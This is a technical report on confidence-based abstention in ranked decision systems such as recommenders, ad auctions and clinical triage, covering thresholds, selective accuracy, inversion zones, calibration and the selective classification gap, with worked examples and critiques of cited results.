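# Confidence-based abstention in ranked decision systems: when withholding a decision improves quality and when it fails

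## What it means for a ranked system to withhold a decision

A ranked decision system scores cases or items, puts them in order, and acts on that order. For example, a film service picks the titles at the top of a user's screen, and software decides which patient file a clinician reads first. By default, such a system decides every case, even for a user who joined a minute ago. With confidence-based abstention, the system acts only when its confidence passes a threshold and leaves the remaining cases to a simple default or a person. The idea dates from the 1950s and often works, but it depends on several assumptions that can fail separately.

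### Three systems

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) groups recommenders, ad auctions and clinical triage queues together because they all involve the same choice of whether to intervene in a case or leave it alone.

A film service might have a popularity ranking that it could show to everybody and a model of individual taste that can promote a film above its place in that ranking. The model may be good at predicting what to promote for someone with 400 ratings, but its predictions for someone with two are guesses, and the service can leave the popularity ranking as it stands for that person. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation study, uses a crude version of this rule, in which consumers who arrive without a profile get recommendations by popularity until they have some history.

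The default can be hard to beat. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) compared a default popularity ranking with a personalised pipeline on film recommendations for users with little history. The popularity ranking had a hit rate of 0.268, roughly the chance that a relevant film appears among the first ten, and the personalised pipeline had 0.008. We can learn little about personalisation in general from one weak pipeline, but the gap does show how much a system can lose by acting when it should have left the default in place.

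In an ad auction, software bids for the right to show an advertisement while a web page loads. It can base its bid on a prediction that this visitor will buy something. If the prediction is uncertain, it can place what Doku calls a contextual-only bid, which depends on the setting in which the ad would appear, not on the visitor.

The clinic's software assigns each patient file to a care pathway, a standard course of treatment for a type of case, so that an insurer can authorise the treatment in advance. It can route the file automatically or send it to a clinician. Doku tested this on 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, with twelve pathways to choose from. The experiment counted a decision as right if the pathway was correct, whether or not the patient got better.

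### Scores, gates and ten patient files

The confidence score c(x) is a number attached to the decision on case x that is meant to be higher when the decision is more likely to be right. It can differ from the score used to rank the items. For example, a film can have a high predicted rating but a low confidence score if the prediction is based on almost no data.

Confidence scores can measure different things. For film ratings, Doku took the number of past ratings for the user or the film, whichever was smaller, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. For the patient files, the score combined the gap between the two most probable pathways with the share of relevant evidence present in the file. For a set of online shopping sessions, it was the predicted probability of a purchase. None of these scores is guaranteed to be higher when the decision is more likely to be right.

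Under a confidence gate, a ranked system acts if its confidence score c(x) is at least a threshold t. Otherwise it abstains, which means it withholds its own decision and uses a fallback. The fallback can be a default ranking, a simpler rule, a person, or nothing at all. Abstaining in favour of a person is called deferral.

Two quantities describe what a gate does. Coverage, φ(t), is the share of cases on which the system acts. Selective accuracy, SA(t), is the share of right decisions among those cases. On a finite set of cases both are a matter of counting, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set out:

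φ(t) = (cases with c(x) ≥ t) / (all cases)

SA(t) = (right decisions among cases with c(x) ≥ t) / (cases with c(x) ≥ t)

Suppose the clinic's software has scored ten files. It chose the right pathway for the files with scores 0.96, 0.92, 0.83, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.48, and the wrong one for those with 0.87, 0.55, 0.37 and 0.21.

| Threshold t | Files routed automatically | Coverage φ(t) | Right among them | Selective accuracy SA(t) |
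| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 6 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 80% | 6 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 60% | 5 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 40% | 3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 100% |

Selective accuracy mostly rises with the threshold, but it drops between 0.6 and 0.8 because that step removes two files the software got right (0.74 and 0.69) and keeps one it got wrong (0.87).

Results were better on Doku's real files. With no confidence threshold, the software chose the right pathway for 34.8% of them. A threshold of 0.4 raised accuracy to 64.3% but cut coverage, the share of files it decided, to 23%. At 0.6, accuracy was 86.4% and coverage was 8%. At 0.95, accuracy reached 98.6%, but coverage fell to 0.9%, leaving more than 99% of the files for someone else to handle.

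Selective accuracy leaves out those files. System quality, V(t), includes them because it is the share of right decisions over all cases, including the ones the fallback decides. In the ten-file example, a threshold of 0.6 sends four files to a clinician, and the software would have got one of the four right (the file at 0.48). If the clinician gets three right, V is 8 out of 10. If the clinician gets only one right, V is 6 out of 10, the same as without a gate, even though selective accuracy rose from 60% to 83%.

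### From bank cheques to the risk-coverage curve

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the theory of withholding a decision in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on documents such as cheques. Worn printing and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow gave the machine the extra option of rejecting a character. In Chow's 1970 sequel, a rejected character goes to a second scan or to manual inspection. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints both papers.

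Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a character if the probability of its most likely reading is below 1 − d, where d is the cost of a rejection on a scale where a correct reading costs 0 and an error costs 1. If a clerk's inspection costs one dollar and a misread character costs ten, d is 0.1, so the machine accepts a reading only if its probability is at least 90%.

Rejection also discards correct answers, as an example in the 1970 paper shows. Two characters are equally common. The signal from the first is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the signal from the second anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5. Three eighths of all signals fall between 0.5 and 1, where either character is possible. The best guess there is the first character, which is right two times out of three, so a machine that always answers gets one eighth of all signals wrong. A machine that rejects every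 signal in this range makes no errors, but it loses two correct answers for every error it avoids. Rejecting them is worthwhile only if an error is more than three times as bad as a rejection.

The modern vocabulary comes largely from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), which adopted the term "selective classification" and described every abstaining classifier by its coverage and its risk. Risk is the average loss on the cases the classifier accepts; if every error counts the same, it is 1 − SA. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which runs from a classifier that answers every case, errors included, to one that never errs and answers as many cases as it can.

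El-Yaniv and Wiener studied that second end in an idealised setting without noise, where one of the candidate rules is always right. Their strategy is to answer only when every candidate rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. With a finite number of candidates, the share of unanswered cases shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With an infinite number, this guarantee can fail. For linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution on which a learner allowed no errors must abstain on every case. They also noted that this strategy, the best one in their setting, does not work by thresholding a confidence score, so a confidence gate, though common and convenient, is not always the best way to abstain.

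### A price or a cap

Somebody has to choose the threshold, and there are two usual ways of posing the problem. One puts a price on each abstention, as Chow did, and minimises the total cost:

cost = d × (share of cases withheld) + (share of cases acted on and decided wrongly)

With a penalty of 1 for an error and d = 0.3 for an abstention, the average penalty over the ten files is lowest at a threshold of 0.6, where one error and four abstentions give (1 + 4 × 0.3)/10 = 0.22. A threshold of 0.9 produces no errors and eight abstentions, for an average of 0.24. If d is 0.1 instead, the higher threshold is better, with an average of 0.08 compared with 0.14 at 0.6. Abstaining never helps when d is above a certain level. For a choice between two options where both kinds of error carry the same penalty, that level is half the error penalty, because even a random guess is right half the time.

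The other way is to cap the number of abstentions and ask for the highest selective accuracy within the cap. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, argued for this because the cost of abstaining is unknown in many applications, and in his simulations the assumed cost had a large effect on how often the classifier abstained. It is easier to find out how many cases human reviewers can handle. If 100 cases arrive each hour and the staff can handle 20, the cap is 20%. For the ten files, a cap of two gives a threshold of 0.4 and a selective accuracy of 75%, and a cap of four gives 0.6 and 83%. Pietraszek also described a variant that fixes a tolerable error cost and abstains on as few cases as possible, which suits a medical test that has to meet a set standard.

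Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the penalty for withholding, the cap and the fixed error target all lead to the same kind of strategy: act when the expected loss is below a threshold, withhold when it is above, and, if necessary, choose at random when it equals the threshold. In the ten-file example, any penalty between 0.25 and 0.5 gives the same threshold as a cap of four files.

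But the proof assumes that the true probabilities are known. With estimated scores, the two formulations go wrong in different ways. Suppose that a change in how doctors fill in the files lowers every score by 0.1. A clinic that sets a fixed penalty for each withheld decision keeps its threshold at 0.6, so its clinicians now get five files instead of four. A clinic that caps the number of withheld decisions still sends them four, but its threshold falls. In general, a shift in scores changes the workload under a fixed penalty and the standard for acting under a fixed cap. A clinic with two reviewers and a full waiting room will probably prefer the cap.

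### The argument in five premises

The argument for a confidence gate is that a system is sometimes wrong and is less confident when it is wrong, so handing the doubtful cases to something better improves the decisions. This simple argument depends on five premises.

1. The confidence score sorts right decisions from wrong ones. In the ten-file example it did so only roughly, and raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 made the automatic decisions worse.

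2. The score still sorts them on the data met in use. People choose thresholds on past cases. A long history of ratings is a fair guide to someone's taste in films until the taste changes, and the history is just as long afterwards.

3. The average gain does not hide a loss for some group. Selective accuracy is one figure for everybody. It can go up while the decisions for, say, patients with a rare diagnosis get worse, or while the gate sends nearly all of those patients to the slower route.

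4. The fallback does better on the withheld cases. The comparison has to be on those cases in particular. A clinician who is right about 90% of all files may do much worse on the ones the software found doubtful, because a thin or contradictory file is hard for people too.

5. Waiting for the fallback costs little. A popularity ranking is there at once. A clinician is not: a threshold of 0.6 on Doku's 10,000 hospital stays would put about 9,200 files in a queue for manual review.

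Any one of these premises can fail while the other four hold. A score that sorts perfectly doesn't help a clinic whose reviewers are three weeks behind, and a quick, expert reviewer helps little if the gate passes along the wrong files. Each premise therefore needs its own test, and this report covers them in turn, starting with the sorting.

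## When a higher threshold always means higher accuracy

In the ten-file example, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 lowered selective accuracy from 83% to 75%. If a clinic knew in advance that this could not happen, it could raise the threshold whenever it wanted fewer errors among the automatic decisions. Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem gives the exact condition under which raising the threshold never lowers selective accuracy. The theorem follows from a simple fact about averages.

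### The band between two thresholds

Raising the threshold from s to t withholds the cases whose confidence is at least s but below t. Call these cases the band. Before the change, the system acted on the band and on everything above it, so its selective accuracy was an average of the two:

SA(s) = w × SA(t) + (1 − w) × (accuracy in the band), where w = φ(t) / φ(s)

The weight w is the share of the old cases that remain after the threshold rises. In the ten-file example, the software got both files in the band from 0.6 to 0.8 right and three of the four files above it, so SA(0.6) is 4/6 × 75% + 2/6 × 100%, or about 83%.

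SA(s) is a weighted average of the accuracy in the band between s and t and the accuracy above the band, SA(t). Raising the threshold from s to t therefore lowers accuracy if the band is more accurate than the cases above it, and otherwise raises accuracy or leaves it unchanged.

An inversion zone is a band of confidence scores in which the system is right more often than it is on all the cases above the band combined. If there is an inversion zone from a to b, raising the threshold from a to b lowers selective accuracy. By the theorem, selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the confidence score has no inversion zones.

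Doku calls the condition "straightforward", since it amounts to requiring that confidence mean what it should, and says the value of the work lies in the tests built on it. That seems right to me as a description of the mathematics. Comparing every band with the cases above it also takes at least as much work as computing selective accuracy at every threshold and looking for a drop. When there is a drop, though, the theorem helps by identifying the cases responsible.

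The condition also has a local form, which looks at a single score instead of a band. Write a(t) for the accuracy of the decisions whose confidence is exactly t, and g(t) for the density of cases there. Differentiating SA(t) gives:

dSA/dt = g(t)/φ(t) × (SA(t) − a(t))

Raising the threshold t therefore increases selective accuracy, SA(t), wherever accuracy at the threshold is below SA(t), and decreases it wherever accuracy at the threshold is above SA(t). In the same way, dropping a mark raises a student's average only if the mark was below that average.

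Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024) needed this local condition for a model of hiring in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*. A firm screens applicants with a score and puts those who pass through a costly trial. People apply only if the firm's published precision, the share of those passing the screen who turn out to be qualified, is at least as high as the trial's cost to them. For a group to switch at most once from staying away to applying as the threshold rises, Horowitz and colleagues had to assume that precision never falls. They note that this assumption is weaker than calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency.

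### Rank alignment asks for more than the gate needs

A confidence score has rank alignment if a case with a higher score is always at least as likely to be decided correctly as a case with a lower one. Rank alignment rules out inversion zones. Every case above a band of scores is at least as likely to be decided correctly as any case in the band, so average accuracy above the band cannot be lower than within it.

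Raising the threshold would never lower accuracy if the score ranked cases by their true probability of being right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that this ranking gives the highest possible selective accuracy at every level of coverage, and that this maximum never falls as coverage shrinks. Real systems have to estimate these probabilities, and their estimates put some cases in the wrong order.

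Some misordering is harmless. Suppose a system's cases fall into four equal-sized bands, with uniform accuracy within each band. The table shows selective accuracy for two such systems as the threshold rises.

| Accuracy by band, lowest confidence first | All four bands | Top three | Top two | Top band only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.65, 0.90 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.900 |
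| 0.50, 0.90, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.733 | 0.650 | 0.700 |

In the first system, the band with accuracy 0.70 ranks below one with 0.65, so rank alignment fails, and the two misordered bands hold half of all cases. Selective accuracy still rises at every step because the theorem's condition depends on the average accuracy of everything above the 0.70 band, which is 0.775. In the second system, the 0.90 band ranks below two bands that average 0.65. Withholding it lowers selective accuracy by more than eight percentage points, and accuracy does not fully recover even when only the top band is left.

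Doku also notes that rank alignment is sufficient but not necessary, though the only examples given are misordered cases with probability zero. These examples make the two conditions look almost identical, but the first system shows that they are not.

Doku advises practitioners to sort cases into confidence bands and check for inversions in accuracy. Passing this check between neighbouring bands is reassuring, because if every band is at least as accurate as the one below it, no whole band can be more accurate than the average above it. But a system can fail the check and still have a working gate, as the first system does. Doku's recalibration procedure would merge the two misordered bands into a single tier on which the system does not act. With a target of 70%, the first system would then act on only the top quarter of its cases, although it could act on three quarters of them at 75%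 accuracy.

In Doku's data, an early, hand-weighted confidence score for advertising sessions from the company Criteo gave a conversion rate of 9.31% in the lowest tier and 6.92% in the middle one. Doku counts this as a violation of the theorem's condition, but it may not be one. The theorem compares the lowest tier with the other two pooled, and Doku gives no rate for the highest tier under that score. If the highest tier was large enough and had a high enough rate, accuracy would still have risen with the threshold. A later logistic regression on the same features put the tiers in order, at 4.79%, 7.56% and 14.48%.

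Doku's other check is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how well confidence and correctness rise together. A positive value does not establish rank alignment, or even the weaker condition. For the second system in the table, the correlation is about 0.07, yet selective accuracy drops from 0.733 to 0.650.

An operator who ignores this can miss an accuracy target by setting the threshold too high. If the second system has to be right 70% of the time, a threshold that keeps the top three bands meets the target, but a stricter one that keeps only the top two misses it. This is why *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a guide to methods that attach statistical guarantees to predictions, does not assume that accuracy rises with the threshold. Its procedure scans many thresholds and uses a conservative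 bound on the error rate at each.

### The test on 10,000 hospital stays

Doku's clearest result comes from the patient files in MIMIC-IV. The software derived twelve care pathways from 3,461 diagnosis codes using non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds groups of codes that tend to occur together. A second model then adjusted the probability of each pathway using 2,604 diagnostic and procedural features. Doku divided the hospital stays into five confidence bands. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other figures.

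| Confidence | Stays | Accuracy in the band | Accuracy in the band and all above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12–0.30 | 5,561 | 23.1% | 34.8% |
| 0.30–0.47 | 2,913 | 35.9% | 49.4% |
| 0.47–0.65 | 869 | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| 0.65–0.82 | 424 | 86.1% | 88.9% |
| 0.82–1.00 | 233 | 93.9% | 93.9% |

Accuracy rises from each confidence band to the next, so the score meets even the stricter condition, which compares neighbouring bands. Selective accuracy also rose at each threshold Doku tried.

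The result at the strictest threshold, 98.6% accuracy at 0.9% coverage, is odd. That coverage is about 90 stays. One error in 90 gives 98.9% and two give 97.8%, so no whole number of errors gives 98.6%. Either one of the figures is slightly off or accuracy was not calculated by counting right and wrong assignments.

Raising the threshold can also withhold many correct decisions, even when accuracy rises. At a threshold of 0.4, the software acts on about 2,300 stays and gets about 1,480 right. Without a threshold, it would have got about 3,480 right, so the threshold sends about 2,000 correct assignments to manual review.

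Accuracy can also rise with the threshold and still be too low to be useful. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use the fact that a system that is right on a share p of all cases and acts on a share c of them cannot have a selective accuracy above p/c. They tested eight small language models on diagnosing very rare diseases, and none put the right disease first in more than 4.6% of cases. Even with a perfect confidence score, such a model could not exceed 46% selective accuracy at 10% coverage.

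A bigger uncertainty in the hospital test is what counted as correct pathway assignment, the accuracy measure, which Doku does not define further. The twelve pathways came out of the factorisation, so clinicians had not labelled the stays with them beforehand. The reference answers presumably came from the factorisation too, or from some rule applied to its output. They differed from the software's final choices, which matched them only 34.8% of the time. But if both drew on the same codes, part of the rise in accuracy may come from that overlap, because a stay with clear, typical codes would get both a high confidence score and a reference label that is easy to match.

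Doku also reports that pathway distributions from MIMIC-IV and from synthetic Medicare claims have a correlation of only 0.16, which suggests that the pathways depend heavily on the data used to find them. The experiment is good evidence that a confidence score can sort thousands of cases without an inversion, but much weaker evidence about whether patients would be sent to the right treatment.

### Right decisions have to outlast wrong ones

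Whether a score has inversion zones depends on how confidence is spread over right and wrong decisions. Let R(t) be the share of all right decisions that survive a threshold of t, and W(t) the share of all wrong decisions that survive it. Then:

SA(t) / (1 − SA(t)) = SA(0) / (1 − SA(0)) × R(t) / W(t)

The left side is the odds that an automatic decision is right. In the ten-file example, a threshold of 0.6 keeps five of the six right decisions and one of the four wrong ones, so the odds are 5 to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.8 keeps three right decisions and the same wrong one, so the odds fall to 3 to 1.

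So selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if R(t)/W(t) never falls. Statisticians who study survival times call this relation the hazard rate order, which Wu and Westling (2022) define through the same kind of ratio in *Nonparametric inference under a monotone hazard ratio order*. They use it to compare how fast patients in two groups die among those still alive. Here, it means that each increase in the threshold must remove at least as large a share of the remaining wrong decisions as of the remaining right ones.

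Plotting R(t) against W(t) gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that the average accuracy at each score rises with the score exactly when the likelihood ratio does. This ratio compares how common a score is among right decisions with how common it is among wrong ones. *Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions* (2020) shows that a likelihood ratio that rises with the score is equivalent to a concave ROC curve, one with no dents. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy as long as the straight line from the origin to the current point on the curve never becomes flatter, a weaker condition that a curve with a shallow dent can still meet.

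A weaker property may be enough for some users. If the curve never dips below the diagonal, R(t) is always at least W(t), and accuracy with the gate is never lower than without it. The ten-file score has this property. Its selective accuracy goes up and down but never drops below the 60% that the software achieves on all ten files.

### Two bell curves

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes the same behaviour using the distribution of margins. A decision's margin is its confidence score, made negative if the decision is wrong. A threshold of t removes every case with a margin between −t and t, leaving correct decisions in the right tail and errors in the left tail. Selective accuracy is the right tail's share of the remaining cases.

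Their main result concerns symmetric distributions that are left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of F(x), the share of margins at or below x, is concave everywhere to the left of the mean. This limits how thick the left tail can be. If a cutoff left of the mean moves further left in small equal steps, each step must remove at least as large a fraction of the margins still at or below the cutoff as the step before. Normal and uniform distributions qualify, and so does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread, even when their peaks are far apart.

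For margins of this kind, selective accuracy always rises with the threshold if accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and always falls if it is below 50%. Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 illustrate these cases, one centred at +0.5 and the other at −0.5.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy, centre +0.5 | Selective accuracy, centre −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
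| 1 | 37.5% | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 91.5% | 8.5% |

For the curve centred at +0.5, a threshold of 1 leaves right decisions that begin half a unit from the centre and errors that begin one and a half units from it. A bell curve thins out proportionally faster farther from its centre, so raising the threshold from 1 to 2 removes 91% of the remaining errors but only 78% of the remaining right decisions. The other curve is the mirror image, with right and wrong exchanged, so raising the threshold there removes right decisions faster than errors.

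The general proof follows the same route. With f as the density of the margins, Jones and colleagues first show that selective accuracy never falls exactly when, for every t ≥ 0,

f(−t) / F(−t) ≥ f(t) / (1 − F(t))

The left side is the rate at which a rising threshold removes the remaining errors, and the right side is the rate at which it removes the remaining right decisions, so the inequality is the hazard condition again. If the distribution is symmetric about a mean μ, the right tail beyond t mirrors the left tail beyond 2μ − t, so the two sides are the values of f/F at two points on the left, −t and 2μ − t. When accuracy is at least 50%, μ is at least zero, so −t is at least as far left as 2μ − t, and left-log-concavity makes f/F at least as large there. Thresholds below μ need a short extra step.

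Without the restriction on the tail, a higher threshold can lower accuracy. Suppose the bell curve centred at +0.5 is replaced with Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is also symmetric but has much thicker tails. Accuracy is 66.7% without abstention, rises to 71.0% at a threshold of 1, then drops to 64.0% at 3 and 54.9% at 10. Such a system is usually right but occasionally makes errors with very high confidence, and a strict enough threshold leaves little except those errors and a similar number of equally confident correct decisions. Jones and colleagues also prove a converse, that a symmetric distribution must be left-log-concave if it gives a rising accuracy curve at every centre where accuracy is at least 50%.

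The result partly explains why confidence gates so often raise average accuracy. Most gated systems are right more than half the time, and their margins often look roughly like a bell curve. The margins don't have to be symmetric on the original scale, because stretching the confidence score in the same way for right and wrong decisions doesn't change the curve of accuracy against coverage. The result also implies that accuracy can fall for a group on which the system is mostly wrong while the average improves.

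### Where the 50% rule stops

Real margins are often lopsided, so Jones and colleagues extend the theorem to skew-symmetric distributions, which tilt a symmetric density to one side by an amount α. If selective accuracy rises with the threshold under the symmetric density, it still rises after a tilt to the right, towards confident correct decisions. If it falls under the symmetric density, it still falls after a tilt to the left.

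The theorem does not cover the opposite combinations, such as a mostly accurate system with a long tail of confident errors. Jones and colleagues found this combination in two datasets, one of bird photographs and one of chest X-rays. In each dataset, the model was right more than half the time on the group with the lowest accuracy, but that group's margins had a skewness of about −0.3. Selective accuracy rose and then fell as the threshold increased. They left open which margin distributions produce such curves.

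Other systems violate the 50% rule. Doku's software was right on only 34.8% of hospital stays, yet its selective accuracy rose throughout as the threshold increased. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports a similar rise for Jev, an AI judge that rates responses. Its accuracy went from 46.89% at a threshold of 0.7 to 69.27% at 0.95, although only 1.72% of the ratings remained at the higher threshold. Neither rise could occur with symmetric, left-log-concave margins, because selective accuracy that is ever below 50% can then only fall as the threshold increases. When a system chooses among twelve pathways, it can be wrong most of the time while its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

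Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 524 questions to each of 20 language models and asked them whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. The replies gave a four-level confidence score. For most models, withholding the less confident answers raised accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 92.7% accuracy on all questions to 98.7% on the 30% it was most confident about, and GPT-5.4 went from 92.4% to 96.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy curve was nearly flat because it kept almost every answer and was right equally often on those it kept and those it withdrew. A flat curve satisfies the no-inversion condition, but it means that withholding answers does not improve accuracy.

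DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of the questions, yet its accuracy fell to 55.1% at 30% coverage and 11.3% at 10%. It kept 18.1% of its answers and withdrew the rest. About a quarter of the kept answers were right, compared with 98.6% of the withdrawn ones. Its confidence was therefore highly informative, but higher confidence meant an answer was less likely to be right. A gate that acted on the withdrawn answers and held back the others would have been 98.6% accurate on 82% of the questions.

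## Calibrated confidence and confidence that sorts

A film service that wants a cutoff needs only a confidence score that puts its cases in the right order. A clinic that wants to know how often its software will be wrong needs the score to be calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the decisions scored 0.8 are correct. A score can have either property without the other, and much of the disagreement about whether calibration helps abstention comes from confusing the two.

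### Stated confidence and observed frequency

A confidence score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

P(decision is right | c(x) = p) = p

Calibration is a condition on the cases that share a score, taken as a group. Some cases with a score of 0.8 may be nearly certain and others close to a coin flip, as long as 80% of all cases with that score are decided correctly.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It divides n cases into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin b by its number of cases n_b:

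ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

With two bins split at 0.5, seven of the ten patient files fall in the upper bin, where average confidence is 0.794 and accuracy is 0.714. The other three have an average confidence of 0.353 and an accuracy of 0.333. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.080 + 0.3 × 0.020, or 0.062. With five equal bins, the same files have an ECE of 0.176, because narrower bins keep overconfident and underconfident cases from cancelling out. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) lists this dependence on the bins among ECE's flaws, but still uses it as the standard measure.

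Perfect calibration guarantees monotone improvement, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If the score is calibrated, SA(t) equals the average of all the scores that are at least t.
2. Raising t removes the lowest of those scores, which cannot lower their average.

### Neither needed nor enough

Suppose the clinic squares every score in the ten-file example. The file at 0.69 now has 0.48 and the one at 0.55 has 0.30, so the scores are much too low, but a threshold of 0.36 passes the same six files that 0.6 did. Any strictly increasing rescaling keeps the same cases at every level of coverage, so a gate can work well with a badly calibrated score.

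For the same reason, measures of sorting do not depend on the scale. The most common is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten files contain 24 such pairs, and the right decision has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79. A random score gets 0.5 on average. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for language models because the confidence they state in words is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of sampled answers can take only a few values.

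Now suppose the clinic gives every file a score of 0.6. The software is right on 60% of the files, so the score is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, and a gate can only act on all ten files or none. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of language models in African languages, makes the same point with a constant confidence of 30%.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two imaginary models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but gives 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. A's ECE is zero and B's is 0.40, yet an investor who acts only on B's 0.6 predictions never makes a mistake.

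B is the better choice for an investor who can skip a trade, but a clinic has to decide every file. With B, it would send 60% of files to clinicians, who would have to be right on about 92% of them to match the 95% accuracy that A achieves alone.

In real models, too, better calibration does not always accompany better sorting. Across 523 image classifiers, Galil and colleagues found that models with lower ECE tended to have higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of −0.44. But the correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets and +0.76 among 28 XCiTs, where the better-calibrated models tended to sort worse.

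### The gap to the best possible accuracy

Rabanser and Papernot compare a confidence score with an ideal one that accepts every right decision before any wrong one. The ideal score reaches the ceiling from the previous section, which is overall accuracy divided by coverage, capped at 100%. The selective classification gap is this ceiling minus the system's actual selective accuracy. In the ten-file example, the gap is zero at 80% coverage because the software keeps all six right decisions. It is 17 percentage points at 60% coverage and 25 points at 40%. Averaging the gap over all levels of coverage gives a single score, and lower is better.

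Sorting the bands better can close only part of the gap between a system's accuracy and the ceiling. The system in the previous section had four equal bands with accuracies of 0.50, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.70, from lowest confidence to highest. At 50% coverage, it acts on the top two bands and is right 65% of the time, while the ceiling is 100%. If its score ordered the bands by accuracy, it would act on the 0.90 and 0.70 bands and be right 80% of the time. Ranking error therefore accounts for 15 points of the 35-point gap. The other 20 would remain because even the best bands contain errors.

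Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

- Irreducible noise is the chance that even the best possible decision would be wrong, averaged over the cases on which the system acts. Two patients with identical files may need different pathways.
- Model limits are the difference, on the same cases, between the best possible decision's chance of being right and the system's.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by acting on the wrong cases, as in the four-band example.
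- Sampling noise comes from measuring accuracy on a finite test set. It shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many.
- The last term covers imperfect training and distribution shift, which widened the gap in their experiments with corrupted photographs and with tissue slides from a different hospital.

The printed formula for model limits does not match this description, and the bound can fail when that formula is used. For yes-or-no questions, the formula compares the system's chance of being right with the chance that the answer is yes. Suppose the true answer is yes one time in ten and the system always answers yes. At 10% coverage, the ceiling is 100% and the system is right 10% of the time, so the gap is 90 points. Noise accounts for 10 of those points, while ranking error and the printed formula account for none. Model limits, measured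 as in the list above, account for the other 80.

The five terms also overlap, so they don't add up to the gap. Noise and model limits are averages over the cases that pass the gate, so a score that lets in the wrong cases can increase both, along with the ranking error. The list is still useful for finding what is wrong with a system.

Much of the gap can come from something other than the confidence score. Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using the same kind of score for both. The average gap was 0.107 for the smaller model and 0.082 for the larger. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The researchers sorted the questions by how well humans and language models agreed on them, so some of the "noisy" questions may simply have been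 hard.

### Four scores on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot also compared four ways to compute a confidence score on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Their classifiers give each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

- Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities.
- Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax. The value of T comes from held-out data.
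- Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain images while the network is learning, and adds an extra class for abstention.
- A deep ensemble averages the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points.

Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, gives the following results for three networks.

| Network | Measure | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
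| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small CNN | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| Small CNN | Average gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | Average gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| WideResNet-50 | Average gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |

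Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small network's calibration error but did not change its gap. The ensemble had more calibration error than temperature scaling on that network, but it cut the gap by about a quarter there and by 21% and 16% on the two larger networks.

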